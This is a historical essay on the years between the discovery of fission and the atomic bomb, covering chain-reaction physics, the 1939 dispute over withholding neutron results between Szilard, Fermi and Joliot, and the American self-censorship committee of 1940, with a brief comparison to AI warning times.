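# How scientists and states used the years between nuclear fission and the atomic bomb

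## The physics and the calendar, 1933 to 1949

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, releasing energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, discovered it in December 1938. On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity, and within a month dropped two more, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the years between, a few physicists who saw the weapon coming tried to keep results out of the journals and to alert their governments. Some later calculated whether a test could set fire to the atmosphere, and in the last year of the war scientists argued over how the country should use the bomb. The United States remained the only nuclear power until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Proposals for international control failed during those four years.

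A technology's lead time is the period between the first credible sign that it is possible and its arrival. Historians usually count the atomic bomb's lead time from the discovery of fission, which gives about six and a half years. The count could also start much earlier or much later, and the fairest starting point depends on what a physicist could reasonably have believed at each date.

### Fission and the chain reaction

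A nucleus consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Because a neutron has no charge, a heavy nucleus does not repel it, so it can enter where a proton would bounce off. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons. They were splitting uranium nuclei but believed they were making new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack proposed that same year that the nuclei were splitting, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

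Four years later Hahn and Strassmann found barium, an element with little more than half the mass of uranium, among the products. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, both physicists in exile, explained this in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939). They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron makes the drop wobble until it stretches, and the positive charges at the two ends then push each other apart and break it at the neck. They estimated the energy of each split at about 200 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles). The most energetic chemical reactions yield a few electron volts per atom (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

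A single fission releases far too little energy to notice. Getting a useful amount requires a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, much as burning wood ignites the wood next to it. Whether this can happen depends on how many neutrons each fission releases and what happens to them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's own account of the project, published in August 1945, lists four fates for a neutron in its second chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*. The neutron can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by an impurity, be absorbed by uranium without splitting it, or cause a fission, which is the only outcome that continues the chain reaction.

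Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. One fission then leads to an average of *kⁿ* fissions in the *n*th generation after it. If *k* is 0.9, 100 fissions become about 35 after ten generations, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, they become about 259. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily. Some neutrons are always lost, so each fission must release comfortably more than one on average for *k* to reach 1. The true figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction needs at least 40 per cent of the neutrons to cause another fission. If the figure were 1.2, more than 80 per cent would have to, and at 1 or below no arrangement of materials would work.

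A chain reaction grows very fast once *k* is well above 1. If each fission causes two more, the tenth doubling produces about a thousand fissions, the twentieth about a million, and after some 80 doublings the total reaches roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Explosive chain reaction*, those 80 doublings take a millionth of a second and release as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT. Almost all of that energy comes at the end, because only a thousandth of the kilogram has split when ten doublings remain.

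In early 1939 physicists needed to know how many neutrons each fission released, and teams at Columbia University in New York and in Paris measured the number within weeks of each other. Szilard and Zinn's *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium* (1939) describes the Columbia experiment, which used 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide, a source of slow neutrons, and a detector for fast ones. The detector gave about 50 pulses a minute when the uranium was exposed to the slow neutrons, and 5 when a sheet of cadmium around the uranium blocked them. The other 45 had to come from fast neutrons emitted by the uranium, and from this Szilard and Zinn estimated about two per fission. The Paris team of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski arrived at 3.5 in April. Both estimates were rough, and the range that physicists generally accepted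 in June 1940 still ran from one to three.

In *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) described a second Columbia experiment from that summer. They compared the number of slow neutrons in a tank of solution with and without 200 kilograms of uranium oxide, and found about ten per cent more with the uranium present. The uranium emitted about 1.2 neutrons for every slow neutron it absorbed, or perhaps 1.5 after a correction. This is lower than the figure per fission because uranium absorbs some neutrons without splitting. They concluded that a chain reaction was possible if something could slow the neutrons down without absorbing many of them. They could not tell whether ordinary water would work, since its hydrogen also absorbs neutrons.

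### The moderator and the two bomb materials

Neutrons need to be slowed because of the make-up of natural uranium. It is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in their number of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. The physicist Niels Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope, and experiments confirmed this a year later. Uranium-238 mostly hinders a chain reaction because it absorbs neutrons without splitting, especially those of intermediate speed. A neutron released by fission starts out fast and has to pass through that range as it slows.

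One remedy is to slow the neutrons outside the uranium. A moderator is a material, such as graphite or heavy water, that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. A good moderator has light nuclei, because a neutron loses more speed when it hits a light nucleus than a heavy one, just as a billiard ball loses more speed when it hits another billiard ball than when it hits a cannonball. The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons, so it has to be extremely pure. When lumps of uranium are spaced out in a block of graphite, neutrons leave one lump, slow down in the graphite, and enter the next lump at a speed at which uranium-235 readily splits. Fermi's team started a chain reaction this way in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

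Such a reactor would not work as a bomb, because a reaction that depends on slow neutrons builds up too gradually. The uranium would heat up and push itself apart before much of it had split. An explosion requires material in which fast neutrons can sustain the chain reaction on their own, which means removing the uranium-238, and it requires enough of that material in one place. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump but cause fissions throughout its volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. Below a critical size, the reaction cannot sustain itself.

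The first bomb material is uranium-235. It has the same chemistry as uranium-238, so no chemical process will separate the two, and any method has to exploit a mass difference of little more than one per cent. In 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale for any element except hydrogen, where one isotope has twice the mass of the other.

Plutonium, the second material, is made from uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within minutes into a new element, neptunium, and then within days into plutonium-239. Plutonium splits about as readily as uranium-235. Because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it more easily than they can separate isotopes, by a wide margin. This gave reactors a military importance that their first designers had not planned for. Ord notes that all five of the great powers that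 worked on fission started on reactors before they knew that a reactor would also produce bomb material. The military importance of reactors also meant that even a dry measurement, such as how many neutrons graphite absorbs, could be worth hiding from an enemy. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, and the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs used plutonium.

### The main dates

| Date | Event | Distance from Trinity |
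|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1933 | Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thinks of a chain reaction driven by neutrons | almost 12 years before |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | 6 years 7 months before |
| March to April 1939 | Teams in New York and Paris show that fission releases spare neutrons | about 6 years 3 months before |
| October 1939 | The US government sets up the Uranium Committee to oversee fission research | 5 years 9 months before |
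| Early 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, calculate that a bomb needs kilograms of uranium-235, not tons | about 5 years 4 months before |
| July 1941 | The British MAUD report judges a bomb feasible within the war | 4 years before |
| September 1942 | The United States commits itself fully | 2 years 10 months before |
| December 1942 | Fermi's reactor runs in Chicago | 2 years 7 months before |
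| 16 July 1945 | Trinity | |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | about 3 weeks after |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 years 1 month after |

### Where to start counting

Speculation about energy in the atom predates everything in the table. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. Neither proposed a mechanism for releasing that energy. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed such talk as "moonshine" in September 1933. He had good reason to, because every nuclear reaction he knew of consumed far more energy in the laboratory than it released.

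Rutherford's remark set Szilard thinking. Szilard told the story in two versions, so the idea may date from September or October 1933, according to the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*. Nearly twelve years passed between that autumn and the Trinity test, and for the first five, until news of fission got out in January 1939, Szilard was almost alone in his warning. (The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same thought in 1934 but made little of it.) It is doubtful whether "warning" is the right word. The historian Alex Wellerstein has asked on his blog, Restricted Data, what Szilard actually proposed in 1933, when nobody knew about fission. Szilard had the form of the process but no element in which it would work. His early candidate, beryllium, was wrong, and at the end of 1938, having ruled out indium as well, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent he had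 assigned to it. A month later, having heard about fission, he cabled London to ignore the request. The twelve years are therefore counted from one man's well-founded suspicion, and the colleagues who dismissed him before 1939 were right about the particular reactions he was proposing.

December 1938 is a much firmer start. By Ord's account, once news of fission got out in January, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Physicists at large had six and a half years before the bomb, but most of them did not think of it as a countdown. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) explains that in the spring of 1939 they imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and that they were correct to think such a bomb a remote prospect. Hardly anyone had considered isolating a substantial amount of uranium-235, and nobody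 had yet discovered plutonium. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Specialists who wanted evidence that the weapon could matter in the coming war had no real warning until 1940, when Frisch and Peierls made a calculation that very few people saw.

Governments had even less time if we count only from when they believed the scientists. Ord divides the American effort into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment, which began in September 1942. By that count, the United States was seriously committed for less than three years before it had a bomb. Counting from Britain's MAUD report gives four years.

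Newspaper readers heard plenty about uranium in 1939. Badash and colleagues found reports of possible uranium explosives in print from February of that year, and in the spring a *New York Times* writer told readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles across. They concluded that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. But the public had no way to tell a sober forecast from a wild one, and after 1940, when scientists and then the government stopped publishing, it had no news either. The first official word that the United States had been building an atomic bomb came after one had destroyed Hiroshima.

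Before the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody could be certain that a bomb would work, so governments had to decide how much to commit to a project that might yield nothing. Ord counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets of the war, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. The Soviet programme expanded immediately afterwards. For the next four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, the United States had a head start over countries that knew what they were trying to build, and its leaders were choosing what to do with a weapon they already had. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

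People who argue about AI cite this history because it is a well-documented case of experts foreseeing a dangerous technology some years ahead. Many of them worry about alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and they disagree about how much time there will be to achieve it. Some expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI takes years to rise far beyond human ability, with visible warning on the way. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether people use warnings well, and the years from 1938 to 1945 offer some evidence. Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* came out of her 2014 work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying early efforts to avert predicted problems. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts Szilard's idea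 and Fermi's first dismissal of it. Ord also had AI in mind, but he cautioned that the bomb came out of a total war between states, whereas companies may well build the next such technology in peacetime.

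## Szilard's attempt to stop publication, 1933 to April 1939

Szilard was thinking about secrecy years before he had important results to protect. He had read Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, and when he thought of a chain reaction the next year, he assumed that if it worked, it could be used to make a weapon. He tried to control the knowledge with a patent, and later with an agreement among physicists over who would see their results.

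### The patent and the letter to Lindemann

Szilard filed the first of several British patent applications on 12 March 1934. In it he set out the general theory of a chain reaction, including the idea that the material must exceed a certain size. He based the scheme on beryllium, which he expected to emit two neutrons for every slow neutron it absorbed. He also named uranium and thorium in one passage as elements with enough stored energy to break up. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he knew from Wells what a working chain reaction would mean and did not want the patent to become public. British law let him keep it secret only if he gave it to the government.

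In September 1935 Szilard went to the War Office's research department at Woolwich to explain his ideas. Two weeks later Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, wrote to Szilard's representatives that the department saw no reason to keep the patent specification secret. The Admiralty, however, accepted the patent in 1936, paid nothing for it, and kept it secret until September 1949.

A secret patent could not stop a laboratory in Berlin from finding the same thing, and Szilard probably never thought it could. Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard filed it to show the idea to the military's technical staff, hoping they would pay for research. They did not. The patent also lost Szilard some goodwill among physicists. According to Weart, leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money, which offended their idea of disinterested science. In May 1936 Szilard drafted letters to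 Rutherford and to John Cockcroft, a physicist at Cambridge, to answer this suspicion. He called himself a sort of self-appointed trustee and suggested that they and a few others, including Fermi and Joliot-Curie, should decide what to do with his patents.

In the same correspondence Szilard told Cockcroft that he was withholding some of his own observations because one implication was rather frightening, though he admitted that he might be exaggerating. He thought he had found evidence of a neutron with four times the usual mass, which might make an abundant source of neutrons possible. This was the first result he withheld as dangerous, and he was almost certainly misreading his data.

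Szilard's plan for an agreement among physicists dates from 1935. He told one professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that something like a conspiracy of the scientists in the field would be necessary. He proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected people to call any action premature until it was too late.

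The physicists Szilard approached responded coolly to his request for secrecy. Nobody had observed a chain reaction, and they thought his was unworkable. Secrecy was also foreign to them. Weart notes that even the scientists who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries believed that closing off open criticism would damage science.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Szilard heard of fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian, at Princeton. He wrote at once, in a letter quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, that the discovery revived all his hopes and fears of 1934 and 1935. In notes headed *America 1938 through November 1940*, he later described wanting two things immediately: an experiment to find out whether fission released neutrons, and an agreement among the few American, British and French laboratories that might do the same experiment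 to keep a positive result within those three countries.

Szilard lost the first week or so to a cold after going out in the Princeton rain. Fermi had reached New York from Italy only that month, but by the time Szilard recovered, Fermi had independently thought of the chain reaction and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Rabi reported a few days later that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

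Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that somebody could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. If a doctor told him he had a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia, he said, he would get excited about it.

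Szilard thought that this conversation established a lasting difference between him and Fermi. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking all the necessary precautions.

Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the ten per cent estimate and still disagreed about what to do, because each was guarding against a different error. Physicists are trained not to claim an effect that may not exist, and Fermi had recent reason to be careful, since the new elements his group believed it had made in Rome were turning out to be fission fragments. Szilard was thinking about a war. On Fermi's odds, there was a nine in ten chance that holding back the results would only delay some colleagues' papers about a harmless phenomenon by a few months. But if Szilard was right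 and they had published, Germany would have the results too.

That arithmetic supports Szilard's case if secrecy works and does little harm. Fermi doubted both, because he regarded publication as part of scientific morality and believed that nuclear laboratories everywhere were already working on fission.

### The letter to Joliot

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whom colleagues called Joliot, ran the Paris laboratory that Szilard considered most likely to find the neutrons. The two men were on good terms, and Joliot had offered Szilard the use of a new high-voltage tube for an experiment (Joliot 1937). In late January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans von Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators, to George Placzek, a physicist who had just come from Paris. It contained the words "Joliot's experiments secret", and Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission.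 He was right, but the telegram may have concerned something else, since Joliot began his fission experiments only after Placzek had left Paris.

Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. He said he was writing only because there was a remote possibility that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, and the letter would help Joliot understand it. Some physicists in New York were asking whether fission released neutrons. If it released more than one, a chain reaction would be possible, and in certain circumstances this might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, "particularly in the hands of certain governments". In the previous few days they had discussed whether to keep such results out of the journals and whether to ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had reached no definite conclusion, but he would cable if they did. If Joliot himself decided that some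 things should not be published, American physicists would seriously consider his opinion.

Szilard later remembered the letter as firmer than it was. In *Reminiscences* he described telling Joliot that physicists should discuss these things privately and publish nothing if neutrons appeared, but in the letter he had only given notice that a request might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. To Joliot in Paris, it therefore looked as though one man without a post was worried, while the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia was competing as usual.

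No cable came, so Joliot, Halban and the third member of the team, Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. "We simply published," Kowarski recalled. Their note in *Nature* on 18 March showed that fission releases neutrons, though they had not yet worked out how many.

### A vote in Washington

Szilard still held to the idea, but he had been busy with the experiment. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, had a block of beryllium sent from England, and got permission to work at Columbia for three months as a guest. Once the equipment was in place, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, on 3 March. Fermi's group borrowed the same neutron source and saw them too.

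German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists mailed the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard then met Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, in Washington to argue about whether to publish them. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Teller were against it. After a long discussion, Fermi said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority's wish if it opposed publication. He agreed to have the journal hold the papers indefinitely.

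Before leaving Washington, Fermi and Szilard learned of the French note. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could work, was still unpublished. He also thought Columbia had leverage over Joliot. If its physicists kept withholding their results, they could read Joliot's while he could not read theirs, and he would have to agree to withhold his own. Fermi was unconvinced, but he agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

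Fermi later made this sound more harmonious. Esposito (2008), in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*, quotes him saying that he, Szilard, Zinn and Herbert Anderson had "agreed privately to delay further publications". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reproduces another remark, in which Fermi said that physicists had started the secrecy before any general or security officer did, and that Szilard was mostly responsible.

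### The cable of 31 March

While Pegram took his time, Szilard's friends sought the support of Niels Bohr, who was visiting Princeton. Bohr did not believe that fission would produce a devastating explosion. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), drawing on Teller's memory of the conversation, links this belief to Bohr's opposition to secrecy, since there seemed little point in hiding something that would never work. Bohr also thought that nobody could keep important results from military experts once the subject was public. He still went along with the attempt and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him before publishing anything on fission, but Weart found that he apparently did not post it straight away.

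Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, was a close friend of Halban's. On 31 March he signed a long telegram to Halban that he and Szilard had drafted. They reported that American authors had agreed to delay papers on neutron emission that were waiting at the *Physical Review*, asked whether Joliot would do the same, and then set out the scheme.

Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would establish priority, the credit for making a discovery first. The journals would delay printing the papers until it was certain that doing so would cause no harm. Meanwhile, the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The plan was the 1935 proposal to Lindemann with a way to protect priority added.

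Sharing manuscripts was meant to let the work continue, and it would have preserved some of the criticism that scientists feared losing. Szilard, Fermi and Anderson needed such criticism later that spring, when they believed they had shown that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction. Placzek visited and explained why that conclusion did not follow.

However, the scheme gave nobody the job of deciding when publication had become safe. An editor's date stamp might satisfy other physicists, but it would not help a laboratory raise money from people who had never heard of the result. And Germany and the Soviet Union, the countries the scheme was meant to exclude, could do the experiments themselves and publish whatever they liked.

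The British agreed within days. Weisskopf had also cabled Patrick Blackett in Manchester, who in the early 1930s had told Szilard that he would have no luck in England with such fantastic ideas. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge that the Americans would cooperate but risked losing out if they alone withheld their papers. Blackett and Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* to join. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also knew of the plan, so he could put anyone who submitted a paper on fission neutrons in touch with the others. Only the French had not yet agreed.

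### Why the French refused

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski discussed at length whether to stop publishing. They were as alarmed by Hitler as the men in New York were. Weart reconstructed their reasons for continuing to publish, largely from what members of the team remembered, and several of those reasons were good.

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. His team also did not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and if others published while they waited, they would lose the credit. They wanted to develop nuclear power for industry, which they thought was much closer than any weapon, and they would have trouble raising funds for it if somebody else appeared to have made the discoveries. They shared the general view that spring that a bomb was remote. They also thought that even if everyone kept the agreement, manuscripts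 passing privately around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists must already have grasped the importance of chain reactions.

The physicists in Paris also had no sign that the proposal came from American physics as a whole, since they saw only the names of two Central European refugees. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. Szilard's position at Columbia was certainly weak. In a letter dated 6 April, in the middle of the exchange with Paris, Pegram recorded that Szilard was a guest of the department until 1 June.

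A news story made matters worse. Science Service, an American agency that supplied newspapers with science news, had reported on 24 February that Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons come from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off seconds later and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. But when the agency covered the French note in March, it called the result a confirmation of what Carnegie had already announced. Weart considers it very likely that the team in Paris saw this. If so, they read that Americans had made their discovery first, and saw that the American press had already published what they were now supposed to keep secret.

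Joliot's group answered around 5 April that Szilard's letter had arrived but the promised cable had not. They called the proposal of 31 March very reasonable but too late, because Science Service had told the American press about Roberts's work in February. Szilard cabled back that the Roberts paper concerned delayed neutrons and was harmless, and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. He added that Columbia had held its papers so far, and asked whether Joliot would hold his or thought that everyone should publish everything. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

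On 19 April Joliot explained himself in a letter. He wrote that the request had embarrassed him very much, because he had been one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But other people were working on the question, and articles in scientific journals and the ordinary press, in France and abroad, had already explained clearly how much energy might be at stake. He insisted that these were his only reasons. In principle he supported an agreement, but he said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

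Joliot did not mention credit or money in his letter. He might well have left those out when writing to a colleague he had just disappointed, so the letter does not refute the fuller list that his team gave in later years. It does narrow the disagreement, because he accepted that some knowledge might be worth withholding and denied only that this group of people could still withhold this knowledge.

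Szilard cabled that, in view of Joliot's reply, the Columbia papers would be published. He later said that a misunderstanding at Columbia had also contributed to the decision. Rabi had visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, which Pegram took as proof that they were no longer secret. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber under a pledge of secrecy. Rabi also warned Szilard that he was the only person in the Columbia group who still wanted to withhold publication, and that his position there would become impossible.

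### What followed in April

The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French note, which gave a figure of between three and four neutrons per fission. This overestimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

According to Weart, the French note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect, and some of them went to their governments. In Britain, G. P. Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest in the idea years before, decided to issue a warning and begin experiments. Publication of the note also helped start official research in Germany, the country Szilard feared most. Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the German War Office that the new physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in existence, and that the first country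 to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences around the same time, though Weart says only that the French work may have played a part there.

### The most optimistic laboratory decides

By early April Columbia was holding its papers, and the Carnegie group, the British and Bohr had all agreed to wait. The scheme failed because one laboratory out of five declined. The Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of situation the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects all of them, and each must estimate whether the step would do more harm than good. Because everyone's estimate contains some error and any one of them can act alone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic person thinks it is safe, even when everybody means well and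 most of them think it is dangerous.

The risk that someone publishes rises quickly with the number of laboratories. Suppose that publication really is harmful, and that five laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, which leaves a 67 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With two laboratories, that chance would be 36 per cent. To reduce the risk for all five to 20 per cent, each would have to be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. If the five instead voted and all followed the majority, they would wrongly publish only if at least three misjudged the harm, which has a chance of about 6 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and the real effect is smaller because physicists who read the same journals do not judge independently.

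Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer somewhat to the group, for example by pooling their evidence or accepting a vote. Fermi had done this in Washington when he gave way to Szilard and Teller. But only three people took part in that discussion. The laboratory whose choice mattered most was in Paris, and nobody had asked its scientists for their view since an inconclusive letter in February.

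If the physicists had voted on whether fission research was dangerous enough to keep secret, the majority might well have chosen to publish, and following the majority would still have led to publication. Joliot was unusual in refusing to wait, but his view of the danger was common. Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb was a remote possibility, and Szilard was nearly alone at Columbia in his concern. Those who went along with him did so mostly out of courtesy or caution.

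The curse also leaves out part of the French team's motives, because it describes people who differ only in their estimates of harm. Joliot's team expected others to publish regardless of what the French did. If they were right, holding back would have lost them the discovery and protected nobody. A laboratory can reason this way even if it thinks the information is dangerous, and pooling opinions about the bomb does not do much to change that reasoning. The French needed reason to believe that their rivals would keep an agreement to withhold results, and the priority rule gave them only some. A prompt cable in February, signed by Fermi, would have given them more.

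### How long the secret could have lasted

Weart judges that the scheme very nearly succeeded and that its failure was disastrous. Going by who had agreed, it is fair to say that it nearly succeeded, but it is much more doubtful that French agreement in April would have kept the secret for long.

The idea of a chain reaction could no longer be kept secret. Physicists on both sides of the Atlantic had reached it independently in January, and Science Service had reported it to newspaper editors in February. The neutron measurement was easier to keep secret, because it required a strong neutron source and an unusual interest in the question. Weart finds that only Paris and Columbia were attempting it before the first French note appeared. But on 23 March, five days after that note, Columbia received a cable in which Cockcroft reported that his own test with a uranium solution pointed to more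 than one neutron for each one absorbed. Physicists at any well-equipped laboratory who had read the French note knew what to look for. German physicists had read it too, and an agreement among the Western laboratories would not have bound them.

Scientists also reached later results in parallel. According to Weart's list, between June 1939 and February 1940 Szilard, the French team, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups each worked out, without publishing, that a reactor would run if somebody found a suitable moderator. Scientists in four countries had reached the same result separately within nine months, so secrecy was not going to last for years.

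The agreement might still have lasted for some months. It only needed to last five months from April, because physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway after war broke out in September 1939. If it had, Joos and Harteck might have written to Berlin later, or with weaker evidence, although they could still have cited the March note. The British would have lost less than the Germans, since Blackett and Cockcroft were to receive the manuscripts.

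On 5 July Szilard wrote to Joliot that he regretted the lack of a universally accepted policy, but that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he wrote, it might still be possible to halt certain kinds of publication and establish "a sort of second line of defense". He was right that the most useful results were still to come. They included a measurement by Fermi's group the following spring, which showed that graphite would serve as a moderator.

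## Self-censorship from 1940 and what secrecy delayed

After war broke out in September 1939, American and Soviet physicists were the main ones still publishing on fission. Szilard hoped the Uranium Committee would restrict American publication. The arguments at Columbia had taught him that younger physicists had the most to lose by withholding papers, so he proposed to Briggs that physicists without established reputations receive extra salary, perhaps from a special fund, for holding back their work. The committee did not take this up. When Szilard raised secrecy at its meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

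### One paper at a time

Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long paper on how a uranium-carbon reactor would behave, which concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay printing it until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof.

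Fermi was harder to persuade. That spring he and Anderson used about four tons of graphite to measure how readily carbon absorbs slow neutrons. They expressed this as a cross section, the effective area a nucleus presents to a passing neutron, and got 3.0 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), low enough for graphite to serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the number out of print, Fermi lost his temper because he thought the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication a year earlier, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, which he did.

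In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard his paper "Atomic Energy from U238" and asked whether he should withhold it. Turner had worked out on theoretical grounds that a reactor would make plutonium, which nobody had yet produced or named, and that this element ought to split as uranium-235 does. Weart notes that Turner did not realize he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied that an official move to withhold papers was under way, a claim that was at best premature. Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

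The *Physical Review* of 15 June then published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's chain, and scientists from as far away as Britain protested the publication. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with fission. Szilard's method relied on authors to see the danger and know whom to ask, so it could not stop a paper like theirs.

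### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had known Szilard and Wigner for years and had talked with them at length about secrecy. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he had a seat in a division of its National Research Council, where he proposed that the council control publication. (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* dates this to April 1940, Weart to about the start of June.) The council set up a Reference Committee for all fields of military interest and put Breit in charge of its uranium subcommittee, whose members included Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey. Breit wrote to journal editors without waiting for further authority.

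Under Breit's plan, editors sent him doubtful papers, which he mailed to the subcommittee before telling the editors what the members had decided. The members let harmless papers through and restricted sensitive ones to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he controlled American publication on fission. No law required anyone to take part. The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and hardly anyone submitted papers.

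The plan resembled the one Szilard and Weisskopf had cabled to Paris, but the circumstances had changed. By late June Germany had defeated France and was occupying it, or was about to, and American physicists could see what a war with Hitler looked like. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The request now came from a committee of the National Research Council instead of two refugees. Joliot, who had refused in 1939, was no longer in a position to publish first.

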